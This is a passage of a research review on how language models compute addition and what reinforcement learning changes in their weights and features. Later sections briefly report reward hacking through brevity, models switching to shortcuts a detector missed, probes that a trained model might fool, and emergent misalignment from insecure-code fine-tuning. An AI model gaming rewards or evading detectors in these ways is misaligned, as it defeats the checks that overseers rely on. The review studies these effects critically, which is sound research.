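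An analysis can also miss an orderly method because it uses the wrong mathematical tools. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a small transformer that learned to multiply modulo 113. The network seemed to use every frequency at once when analyzed with the tools that revealed rotation in addition. A transform suited to multiplication showed that the network turns each number into an exponent and adds the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Some of what looks like a loose collection of rules in a language model could likewise have a structure that analyses have so far missed.

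The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is consistent with computing the sum's rough size and exact last digit separately. Once the last digit is known to be 5, any estimate from 91 to 99 identifies the sum as 95. Lindsey and colleagues call the feature that supplies the 5 a lookup table. A table of a hundred digit pairs and a rotation with period 10 would give the same last digit for every sum, so only a study of the model's internals can show which one it uses.

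When asked how it got 95, Haiku describes carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of calculating in a single step. Training that rewards a good explanation of carrying could therefore improve the explanation without changing how the model calculates.

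Each team measured how much its account explains, but the figures answer different questions.

| Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small modular network | Variation in the output scores that five frequencies account for | 95% |
| GPT-J | Effect of a rebuilt helix, relative to the real activations | 86% |
| GPT-J | Performance with the important neurons' inputs calculated from the helix, relative to their real inputs | about 75% |
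| Llama 3 8B | Performance that the selected components account for | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | Important neurons that match a listed rule | 91% |

The 96% for Llama shows which components matter but doesn't show that they work by simple rules. The 91% depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as a match, which was an overlap of 60%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic gives no overall percentage and cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Of these models, only the small network has a nearly complete explanation.

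### Carrying across columns

None of the methods described so far needs a separate step for carrying. For 58 + 17, the circle with period 10 adds 0.8 and 0.7 of a turn to get 1.5 turns, so the answer ends in 5. The line and the circle with period 100 put the total near 75, which already includes the carried ten. This works when the whole answer is a single token. A model that writes its answer digit by digit has to include any carry from the column to the right when it computes each digit.

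*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models use separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. This finding does not explain how a carry gets from one digit to the next.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) looks for the carry in models that add several numbers. It describes each column by the total of its digits and the carry from the right. In 58 + 17, the tens column has a total of 6 and an incoming carry of 1, so its digit is 7. When a model is about to write a digit, its activations form clusters, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Within each cluster, they separate further by incoming carry. Mistakes are most common when the activations fall between clusters.

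The activations therefore contain information about the carry, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, urges care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. A stronger test would be to change only the carry information. If the model uses it, the digit it writes should change by one.

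A model can learn an explicit carry if its training requires one. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer learned to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the model represented the carry into the next digit, and the representations of different carries lay along a ring. According to the paper, this is consistent with studies that found no carrying algorithm in large pretrained models, because their training data never required systematic carrying. If so, the choice of training sums affects a model's method as well as its accuracy. However, this was supervised training on a narrow task, and training a pretrained model with a reward might not produce the same result.

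When a model writes out each column and its carry as text, it needs to add only a few single digits at a time, and it can read the carry back later. The harder part is then keeping track of the columns, which the tiny models in the Stanford student project failed to do on longer numbers. Studies of one-step answers such as 68 can't explain this failure.

These findings may also be a poor guide to current models. The pretrained models in the detailed studies above came out between 2019 and 2024, and they answered the sums without written working. Newer models often reason at length before answering. They may use similar circuits for the small sums along the way, but these studies don't test that.

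### What it means for addition to be stored

GPT-J's ability to add 23 and 45 is spread across much of the network. Early layers represent the numbers, attention heads bring them together, some MLPs combine them, and later MLPs turn the result into an answer. None of these studies found a table with an entry for each sum. The closest things to stored facts are partial results, such as the last digit of 6 + 9, that are used in many sums.

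Other tasks use some of the same parts. When GPT-J subtracted 23 from a number, the helix had 95% of the effect of the real activations, close to the best result for any task in which the model computed a new number. When it multiplied by 1.5, the helix had 66% of the effect. The neurons that perform the operations are less widely shared. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation, and *Modular Arithmetic* reports that the circuits for addition and subtraction are largely distinct. Some parts are also used outside arithmetic problems. Haiku, for example, uses its fact about 6 and 9 to predict the year in a journal citation.

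Addition depends heavily on MLPs in the middle and later layers, which is also where Yan and colleagues place the retrieval of leaked answers. Location alone therefore can't show whether a model is remembering an answer or calculating it.

Training with a reward could improve addition by changing any of these parts. If GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 arise in the final stage, training could correct many of them by separating 68 more clearly from 58 and 78. Accuracy would then rise on sums the model had never seen, without any change to the part that combines the two numbers.

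## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

To find out which parts of a model reinforcement learning changes, researchers compare the model before and after training. They can subtract one set of weights from the other, which shows exactly how each weight changed but not what the changes do. They can also give both versions the same text and compare their activations, using tools that break the activations into recognisable features. These results are easier to interpret, but the tools may miss some changes.

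### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of a range of public models before and after training. They counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. In their main comparison, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for more than 8,000 steps without any SFT, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

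Reinforcement learning changed only about 31% of the weights in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, but that is more than two billion weights. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, almost every weight matrix changed to a similar degree. Changes to two billion weights could include stored answers, better addition and a new answer format, so we can't tell from the count which of these a model learned.

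The reward does not seem to explain why only a small share of the weights changes, either. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct responses, 91% of the weights stayed the same. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference. They conclude that the main factor is how closely the training responses resemble what the model would already write. Shenfeld and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about forgetting.

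Rounding also makes the share of weights that change look smaller. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can store are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before the stored number changes. At the learning rate of 0.0000005 that Mukherjee and colleagues used in some of their runs, a move that large would typically take more than a hundred steps in the same direction. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that rounding exaggerates the pattern but does not cause it. It found that reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, tends not to change the weights that contribute most to a matrix's dominant directions.

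In two further experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a training run but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. Every weight in the new models was within 0.0001 of its value in the originals. The new model trained on mathematics scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original. Updating the frozen weights was evidently unnecessary, although the researchers had to complete a full run first to learn which weights to freeze.

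Runs that differed only in their random seed changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. Rounding may explain part of this, because bfloat16 stores small weights more finely, so they change more easily in any run. Two runs can also change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that, unlike SFT models, models trained separately by reinforcement learning do not move in shared directions. It also finds that most of the changes are in the intermediate layers and that more weights change as training continues.

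### Matching features across models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features. If x stands for the activations at one token position, the autoencoder learns to approximate them as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature at this position. Nearly all the z's are zero. In the version that Du and colleagues used, 32 of 12,288 features are active at a time. At the equals sign in "23 + 45 =", the active features might include one for "the answer ends in 8" and another for "an equation is about to end".

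Two autoencoders trained separately, one on each copy of a model, number their features arbitrarily and may divide the activations differently. Feature 500 in one has no particular connection with feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by processing the activations of both copies together. It produces one list of strengths but has a separate set of directions for each copy. The length of a feature's direction indicates how much that copy uses the feature, so researchers can calculate

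share = ‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

where the double bars mean length. If the lengths are 2 in both copies, the share is 0.5 and the two copies use the feature equally. If the length is 0.5 in the base model and 2 in the trained one, the share is 0.8. A share of 1 means that only the trained model has the feature.

Du and colleagues instead train one ordinary autoencoder on activations from the base model and all the saved checkpoints, then keep it fixed. Each feature therefore has the same direction throughout training, and only its strength can change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses an autoencoder trained only on the original model, a version of Gemma 3 1B. Any change in the features must then come from the model rather than the autoencoder, but the autoencoder has no dedicated direction for a feature that appears only after fine-tuning.

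All of these tools can miss changes, so a study that finds few new features may have missed others. The autoencoder that Du and colleagues trained leaves about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that fine-tuning can cause.

### New features from SFT and from reinforcement learning

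Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on correct responses written by the larger Qwen3-32B. They then used crosscoders to compare the middle layer of each trained model with that of its base model.

Most features had a share near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced many features with shares above 0.8, and a smaller number near 0, which the trained model had effectively dropped. Reinforcement learning produced few of either. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also trained a single crosscoder on the base model, the SFT model and the reinforcement learning model, and it again attributed many more features to SFT than to reinforcement learning.

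Shi and colleagues attribute the contrast solely to the training method, but the SFT responses also came from another model, and the learning rate for SFT was 50 times as high. Mukherjee's team found that SFT on a model's own responses changes few weights. Such training might also add few features. The experiment is therefore good evidence about imitating a stronger model, but weaker evidence about SFT in general.

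Shi and colleagues also saved each model five times during training and listed the 50 features with the highest shares at each point. For SFT, many of the same features stayed on the list from early on. For reinforcement learning, the lists had almost nothing in common until near the end, which they interpret as gradual and continuing change. But if few features stand out, the top 50 will include many near-ties, and small errors can reorder them. Each list also came from a separately trained crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues warn that features from separate crosscoders are not directly comparable. The evidence that SFT forms its features early is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning keeps replacing its features.

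### Features shared by five tests

Shi and colleagues wanted to know why reinforcement learning also helped with other subjects when the two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, had trained only on mathematics. They used five multiple-choice tests of science, medicine and common sense. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 38.0% to 47.8%, but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 53.7% to 55.6%. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the averages fell to 32.6% and 40.8%, respectively.

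One test, CommonsenseQA, accounts for more than half of the smaller model's gain. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on it, about the 20% expected from guessing among five options, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.6%. The smaller model could probably answer more of the questions than its score suggests, but failed to give its choices in a form the test could score. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 50.5%, perhaps by correcting some of these failures.

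To find the features responsible, the researchers collected questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. They measured how much more strongly each feature was active in the trained model at the last token of the prompt, and kept the features with the largest differences. Fifty features passed this filter on all five tests for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B.

They then ablated these features in the trained models by setting their strength to zero, and amplified them in the base models by fixing their strength at 3. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points. LogiQA and PIQA, which test logic and everyday physics, were not used to choose the features.

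| Test | Trained Qwen3-4B, ablated | Trained Qwen2.5-7B, ablated | Base Qwen3-4B, amplified | Base Qwen2.5-7B, amplified | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 | 20% |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 | 20–25% |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 | 25% |
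| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 | 25% |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 | 50% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that these features cause the generalisation, but they scored the interventions only on questions that the base model had got wrong and the trained model had got right. The trained model therefore starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance that changed some answers would produce negative numbers in the first two columns and positive numbers in the next two.

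The last column shows roughly how much disturbance alone could change the scores. If amplification made a base model choose at random, its score would rise from zero to the guessing rate. In half of the 14 cases, the observed gain is no larger than that. The 55.6-point gain on SciQ is the hardest to explain as disturbance because it is more than twice the guessing rate. A trained model reduced to guessing would lose 75 points on a test with four options, so none of the losses is too large to be explained by disturbance.

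Shi and colleagues don't report a control in which they ablate or amplify the same number of randomly chosen features, matched for how active they usually are. They also don't report how the interventions affect a whole test, including the questions the base model already gets right. If amplifying a set of features corrected 20 wrong answers and made 20 correct ones wrong, it would look successful in this table without improving the model.

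The overlap between tests could come from general reasoning features, but it could also come from features that help the model pick an option. All seven tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers selected the features at the point where the model is about to answer. Checking what text activates the 50 features would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Formatting features near the output

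Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics for 600 steps, compared 13 checkpoints, and checked what text activates the features that changed. About ten features accounted for most of the change at layer 27, the last or second-to-last of the model's 28 layers. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the beginnings of new steps and the edges of mathematical notation. Those that weakened respond to the people, objects and units in a problem, and to connecting text. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

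The largest change in any feature was nearly five times as great at layer 27 as at layer 6. This is compatible with the even spread of weight changes that Mukherjee's team found. Each layer adds to what it receives from the layers before it, so small changes throughout the model can build up into a large difference in activations at the end.

To test whether the strengthened features affect the answers, Du and colleagues steered the base model by adding the features' directions to its activations as it generated text. A number called the dose sets how much they added.

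| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model, dose 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Base model, dose 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Base model, dose 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Base model, dose 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At the best steering strength, the steered model does slightly better than the trained one, and steering in random directions has no comparable effect. The abstract's figure of around 80% of the gain recovered doesn't match the table. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 questions, so the two models differ by only two correct answers on the strict score. The steered model's seven extra correct answers on the lenient score could also be due to chance. The clear effect of steering is that the model uses the tags.

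A fixed direction added this close to the output mostly makes certain tokens more likely. This is well suited to teaching a format, because an answer tag is the same token whatever the problem. But it can't supply the answer to a sum, because the direction stays the same while the answer changes, from 68 for 23 + 45 to 75 for 58 + 17.

Reinforcement learning also changes a model internally in ways that resemble the effects of a good prompt. Du and colleagues compared how each feature changed during training with how it changed when they put solved examples in the base model's prompt. The two sets of changes correlated at 0.46, and the features that weakened most were largely the same. In a mathematics-specialised base model, training weakened some features that respond to malformed characters, stray code and endless blank lines, so part of the benefit may come from avoiding such failures.

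After another 2,000 training steps, strict accuracy was 40.8% and the tag rate was 98.3%. Lenient accuracy had also risen, from 30.0% to 40.8%. On 120 questions, that is 13 more correct answers, a gain of a little under two standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. This suggests, but doesn't firmly establish, that the model got better at reaching the answer as well as at formatting it.

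A model can give better answers after reinforcement learning without having gained a new ability. On the 29 GSM8K problems used in the pass@k test, a related base model could already answer each one correctly within 64 attempts.

### Features that arithmetic depends on

Du and colleagues also looked for features involved in the calculation itself. They kept features that met four conditions, including being active in the base model's rare correct responses and becoming stronger on several mathematics benchmarks during training. They then ablated these arithmetic features in the trained model.

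| Test | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, lenient accuracy | 35.8% | 24.2% |
| MATH-500, lenient accuracy | 20.8% | 11.7% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | – | 2 points lower |
| Logic and science questions | – | Almost unchanged |

Unlike Shi and colleagues, this team also ablated random sets of features of the same size, which had almost no effect on accuracy. Ablating a set of formatting features had almost no effect on accuracy either. The effects also matched the features removed. When they ablated the arithmetic features, the model still wrote what looked like orderly working but used wrong numbers and made mistakes in the intermediate steps. When they ablated the formatting features, the layout changed but the answer stayed correct.

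The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's main comparison shows a loss of 11.6 points, but the paper also reports losses of 30 points on GSM8K and of 34 to 37 points across four training algorithms, without explaining why these are so much larger. Scores fell each time, so the features probably matter for arithmetic in this model.

Reinforcement learning may not have improved the model's arithmetic by strengthening its arithmetic features. When the researchers held these features at a fixed strength in the base model, accuracy rose by at most 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. The features stayed active throughout the trained model's responses but faded in the base model's, so the researchers suggest that arithmetic depends on activity the model must keep up as it writes. A simpler explanation is that different sums need different feature strengths, as the helix for 68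 differs from the one for 75, so no fixed setting would suit them all. If the features come from layer 27, like most of the analysis, they may also carry results to the output after earlier layers have done the calculation.

If ablating the same features in the base model reduced its accuracy in the same proportion, the trained model would seem to be using mechanisms that existed before training. If the base model's accuracy barely fell, training would have made the features more important.

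In one longer run, responses shrank to 9 tokens on the training prompts but not on new problems. Du and colleagues call this reward hacking through brevity and report that the arithmetic set stayed stable. But the model had probably memorised many of the answers, because nine tokens are too few for written working, and small models can rarely solve competition problems without it. Changing a number in each training problem would test this explanation.

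In the larger 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the features that strengthened most again responded to formatting, but the ablation experiments were inconclusive. Du and colleagues also describe a synthetic test, with features known in advance, to find out whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but they report no result from it.

### Learning when to use a method

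A model may also solve more problems by choosing better moments to check a sum or start again, even if its addition stays the same. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the ability to carry out such steps from the knowledge of when to use them. They compared nine base models with versions trained to reason at length. Four of those versions were trained by reinforcement learning, four by SFT on responses from DeepSeek-R1, and one by both.

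The researchers used a small autoencoder to sort the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result. For each category, they trained a direction that, when added to the base model's activations, pushes the model towards that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the response with some guidance from the trained model. If both models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the trained model's activations to select a category, and the hybrid adds that category's direction before the base model produces the token.

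The fairest comparison is between Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, and a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, trained from the same base by supervised fine-tuning.

| Test and training method | Base model | Hybrid | Trained model | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| GSM8K, SFT | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
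| MATH-500, reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| MATH-500, SFT | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Other MATH problems, reinforcement learning | 65.7% | 80.6% | 95.9% | 49% |
| Other MATH problems, SFT | 65.7% | 69.7% | 97.5% | 13% |

On average across all sizes, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning and 11% of the gain from SFT. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, whereas SFT on another model's responses teaches it new ones.

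They included the kind of control that the study by Shi and colleagues lacks. On the two pairs they checked, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain. With a randomly chosen category, it recovered only 20% to 28%, and with random directions in place of the trained ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model. Both the specific directions and the choice between them therefore matter.

The conclusion still goes somewhat further than the evidence. Venhoff and colleagues trained the directions to reproduce the trained model's next token, so the hybrid contains some new learning. The trained model also supplies information throughout the response. A choice among 15 categories can carry almost four bits, so 100 choices could in principle carry nearly 400 bits, while identifying a three-digit answer takes only about ten. The researchers argue that so few directions, applied to 5% to 12%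 of tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning, can't determine the answers. That seems likely, but they don't test it directly.

The base models may have scored below their actual ability. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 69% on GSM8K, below the 14-billion-parameter model's 77%, which suggests the prompt or the token limit lowered its score. Some of the easily recovered gain may come from correcting that problem. On the two harder tests, the hybrids for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models recovered only about half of what reinforcement learning had added. The other half could include better calculation, new methods or better timing than the hybrid can reproduce.

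Low recovery after SFT is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may not capture well what SFT changes. Their comparison is also less fair for small models. The smallest SFT model scored 93% on MATH-500 and the reinforcement learning model of the same size scored 59%, so the hybrid had much more to recover for the SFT model. The two models also started from different base models.

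### General features or formatting

These studies broadly agree that reinforcement learning reuses most of what the base model already has. It usually alters fewer weights and adds fewer new features than SFT on responses from another source, and researchers can partly reproduce its effects by steering the base model. These findings fit the view that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely.

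Steering is biased towards that view, however, because it works best for changes that are the same for every prompt. It can make a model use tags, write out its steps or check its work more often, but it can't easily reproduce a change that depends on the numbers being added, such as separating 68 more clearly from 58 and 78 at the end of GPT-J's calculation. If reinforcement learning improved addition in that way, steering would not reveal it, and a feature comparison might show only a small change near the output.

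The studies disagree about what the reused features do. Shi and colleagues describe them as a general mechanism that helps across subjects, while Du and colleagues find that they mostly handle formatting. The disagreement may be partly because one team studied the middle layer on multiple-choice questions and the other studied a late layer on mathematics problems. Yan and colleagues looked for retrieved answers after training on spurious rewards and found signs of them in still other layers.

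The word "formatting" is also broad. An answer tag doesn't help a model add, but a feature for arithmetic operators or new steps could lead the model to write "20 + 40 = 60" on a separate line and then use the 60, which would make the final answer more reliable. Lenient accuracy can show whether this happens, but measuring a gain of a few points would require a test with more than 120 questions.

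The evidence for formatting is stronger, because Du's team used random controls and scored correctness separately from presentation. The two sets of features could also do much the same thing. Researchers could test this by amplifying the features from the multiple-choice tests in a base model as it answers new sums in its own words. They would score every answer both strictly and leniently, then repeat the test with random features. If only the strict score rose, the features would be helping with presentation. A rise in the lenient score that random features didn't match would be evidence that they help with the arithmetic, or at least with choosing how to do it.

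Most of these experiments used Qwen models that could already solve many of the training problems, so they provide little evidence about skills a model lacks. Sun and colleagues' HAS puzzles, which the model could not solve at all before training, would be a better place to look for new features.

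## Rewards aimed at a concept, and narrow rewards with broad effects

Comparing a model's features before and after training shows what a reward changed, but only afterwards. Some researchers try to choose the change in advance, by writing the training problems around a concept or by using the model's features during training. Others have rewarded a narrow behaviour, such as giving bad advice about cars, and found that the model's behaviour changed much more broadly.

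### Quizzes built around a concept

*CORE* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model can state a concept and still fail to use it. GPT-4o could state the rational root theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve certain polynomial equations. But it misjudged a problem that swapped the letters usually used for the numerator and denominator.

As a wider check, the researchers gave several models each multiple-choice question four times, with the options in different orders, and counted only the questions a model got right every time. Qwen2-Math-7B's score fell from 74% to 46%. They attribute the drop to shallow shortcuts, but chance errors would also lower the score. A model with an independent 74% chance of answering each version correctly would get all four right only about 30% of the time.

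The training and test material came from a Chinese algebra textbook, which the researchers translated themselves because models were less likely to have seen it in English. The book supplied 236 explanations of concepts and 140 exercises for testing. A larger Qwen model wrote 1,200 quiz questions from the explanations, and GPT-4o rejected 90 of them, leaving 1,110 for training.

The simplest version of the method, CORE-Base, is ordinary GRPO on these quizzes, with four rollouts per question. CORE-CR adds a step when all four fail, since the model would otherwise learn nothing from that question. It puts the concept text in front of the question, samples new responses, and replaces some of the failed ones with them. For example, if a model kept answering 65 to "58 + 17 =", the trainer would add an explanation of carrying and let it try again.

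Each replacement earns a bonus of 0.4 on top of its normal reward, even if it is wrong, according to the formula. In a group with two wrong replacements and two wrong originals, the replacements would get an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. The method would then favour the wrong replacements over the wrong originals, on the assumption that the concept text has at least improved the working.

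CORE-KL also applies only when all four rollouts fail. It samples a response with the concept text in the prompt, then trains the model to give similar next-token probabilities without the text. No version has the concept text in its prompt during testing.

The table shows Qwen2-Math-7B's percentage scores, based on the most common answer among 21 responses. TheoremQA tests the ability to apply theorems, TabMWP consists of word problems about tables, and Gaokao is the Chinese university entrance exam.

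| Test | Before training | SFT | Ordinary GRPO on the quizzes | CORE-CR | CORE-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook exercises | 46.4 | 45.0 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TheoremQA | 34.6 | 44.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 44.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.7 | 19.7 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 32.9 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 55.3 | 46.5 | 59.5 | 58.4 | 59.5 |
| MATH | 69.1 | 59.4 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| TabMWP | 90.2 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 90.6 |
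| GSM8K | 89.8 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| Average of all eleven tests | 62.9 | 60.6 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 |

Training on the quizzes with ordinary GRPO raised the average by 2.4 points, and adding the concept text raised it by only another 0.6 or 0.7. The larger differences amount to only a few questions. On the textbook exercises, CORE-KL beat ordinary GRPO by seven questions out of 140. The TheoremQA scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 52, so the 9.6-point gain there is probably five questions.

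Gao and colleagues also trained three other models with CORE-CR, but compared them only with their untrained versions. From these results, we can't separate the effect of the concept text from that of the quizzes.

| Model | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.8 points | +3.3, TabMWP | −1.7, MATH |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +0.3 points | +3.3, Minerva Math | −2.9, Gaokao questions |
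| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.4 points | +1.3, MMLU-STEM | −1.4, TabMWP |

### Understanding or better practice

To check whether the trained models were using the concepts, the researchers read responses to 19 textbook exercises. CORE-CR and CORE-KL had both solved these, while at least one of the untrained model and the model trained with ordinary GRPO had failed. In ten cases, both CORE models' responses named the right concept and applied it with no sign of guessing. The other nine cases were mixed. But the researchers didn't label the other models' responses in the same way, and the model trained with ordinary GRPO had also solved 12 of the 19.

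A more direct test rewarded the model for using the concept itself. A second copy of Qwen2-Math-7B checked each response, and responses that applied the target concept correctly received an extra 0.4 in reward, whether or not the final answer was right. The model trained this way scored 69.7% on MATH, compared with 71.1% for ordinary GRPO. Rewarding visible use of a concept evidently didn't make the model better at solving problems, at least when the checker was no stronger than the model.

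Better practice material explains most of these results. Random rewards produced almost no gain in this model, so the correct answers to the quizzes mattered. The quizzes didn't have to come from a stronger model, since CORE-CR still raised the OlympiadBench score from 28.7% to 32.9% with 670 quizzes written by the instruction-tuned version of the same model. But TabMWP's word problems about tables don't require university algebra, so the gain there must come from something more general than the 236 concepts. Running GRPO on 1,110 ordinary problems of similar difficulty would show whether organising the material by concept helps.

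### Rewards read from a model's features

A trainer can also use features to compute the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this on false claims in long factual answers, which take a lot of work to check. The team works at Goodfire, a company that studies model internals. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT by reinforcement learning, using probes, which are small classifiers that estimate a property from a model's activations.

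Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first used web search to label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. The researchers trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. Further probes then estimate whether the retraction or correction is good, and the reward is that estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

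The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this reduction. Ten of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in ordinary writing. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from fixing or retracting false claims. Gemma without the reinforcement learning, but with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, made roughly 31% fewer false claims.

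The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Computing rewards with the probes for 300 steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,000. But Gemini also graded the final test, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both the training and the measured result.

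During training, the reward probes use the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. This makes it harder for the trained model to learn activations that fool the probes, but it also means the reward still depends only on the text. Two models that write the same correction earn the same reward, even if one recalled the fact and the other guessed. A probe for "this sum is correct" would have the same limitation. It could replace an answer checker, but it wouldn't show whether the trained model had added 23 and 45 or remembered 68.

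*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from human preferences and computes each score from the features of a sparse autoencoder. A trainer can then see which features raised the score, for example whether a response to a sum earned credit for correct working or for a confident tone. This doesn't show the trainer what a model trained on those scores will learn.

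### Controlling where a model learns

Gradient routing acts on the update instead of the reward. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the trainer attaches a mask to each piece of training data that decides which parts of the network can learn from it. If a is an activation and m is its mask, the network uses

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where "stop" leaves the value alone but blocks the gradient. The expression always equals a, so the network's output doesn't change. When m is 1, the weights that produced a learn as usual, and when m is 0, they learn nothing through it.

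Cloud and colleagues pretrained a 303-million-parameter language model and restricted what it learned from the word "California" to a single activation value in each of the middle layers. Adding a number to that value later made the model write about California. The value had also become associated with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had restricted only "California" in this way. They call this absorption. It means a trainer can label a few examples and still capture related ones.

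The language models in this work learned by predicting text, but the researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a small network that moved around a grid. They rewarded it for reaching two kinds of square, called diamonds and ghosts, although they wanted it to seek only diamonds. They routed the two behaviours to separate modules and then removed the ghost module. This steered the network towards diamonds even when only 1% of the training data was labelled.

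*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to post-training, where a flawed reward also reinforces unwanted shortcuts. In its experiments, penalising the shortcuts that a detector could recognise wasn't enough, because the models switched to ones it missed.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a supervised method, blocks a concept instead of giving it a separate place. The trainer picks directions in the activations that represent an unwanted concept and removes them during training, so the model has to fit the examples without using those directions.

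Either method could in principle help with addition. A trainer might route all sums with a carry to a chosen set of neurons, then remove those neurons to see what the model had learned there. But routing only controls where the model learns, so those neurons could end up holding either a general rule for carrying or a stored answer to each sum.

### Bad advice and a change of persona

To study unintended spread, researchers reward one narrow behaviour and look for changes elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that SFT on insecure code could make GPT-4o give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

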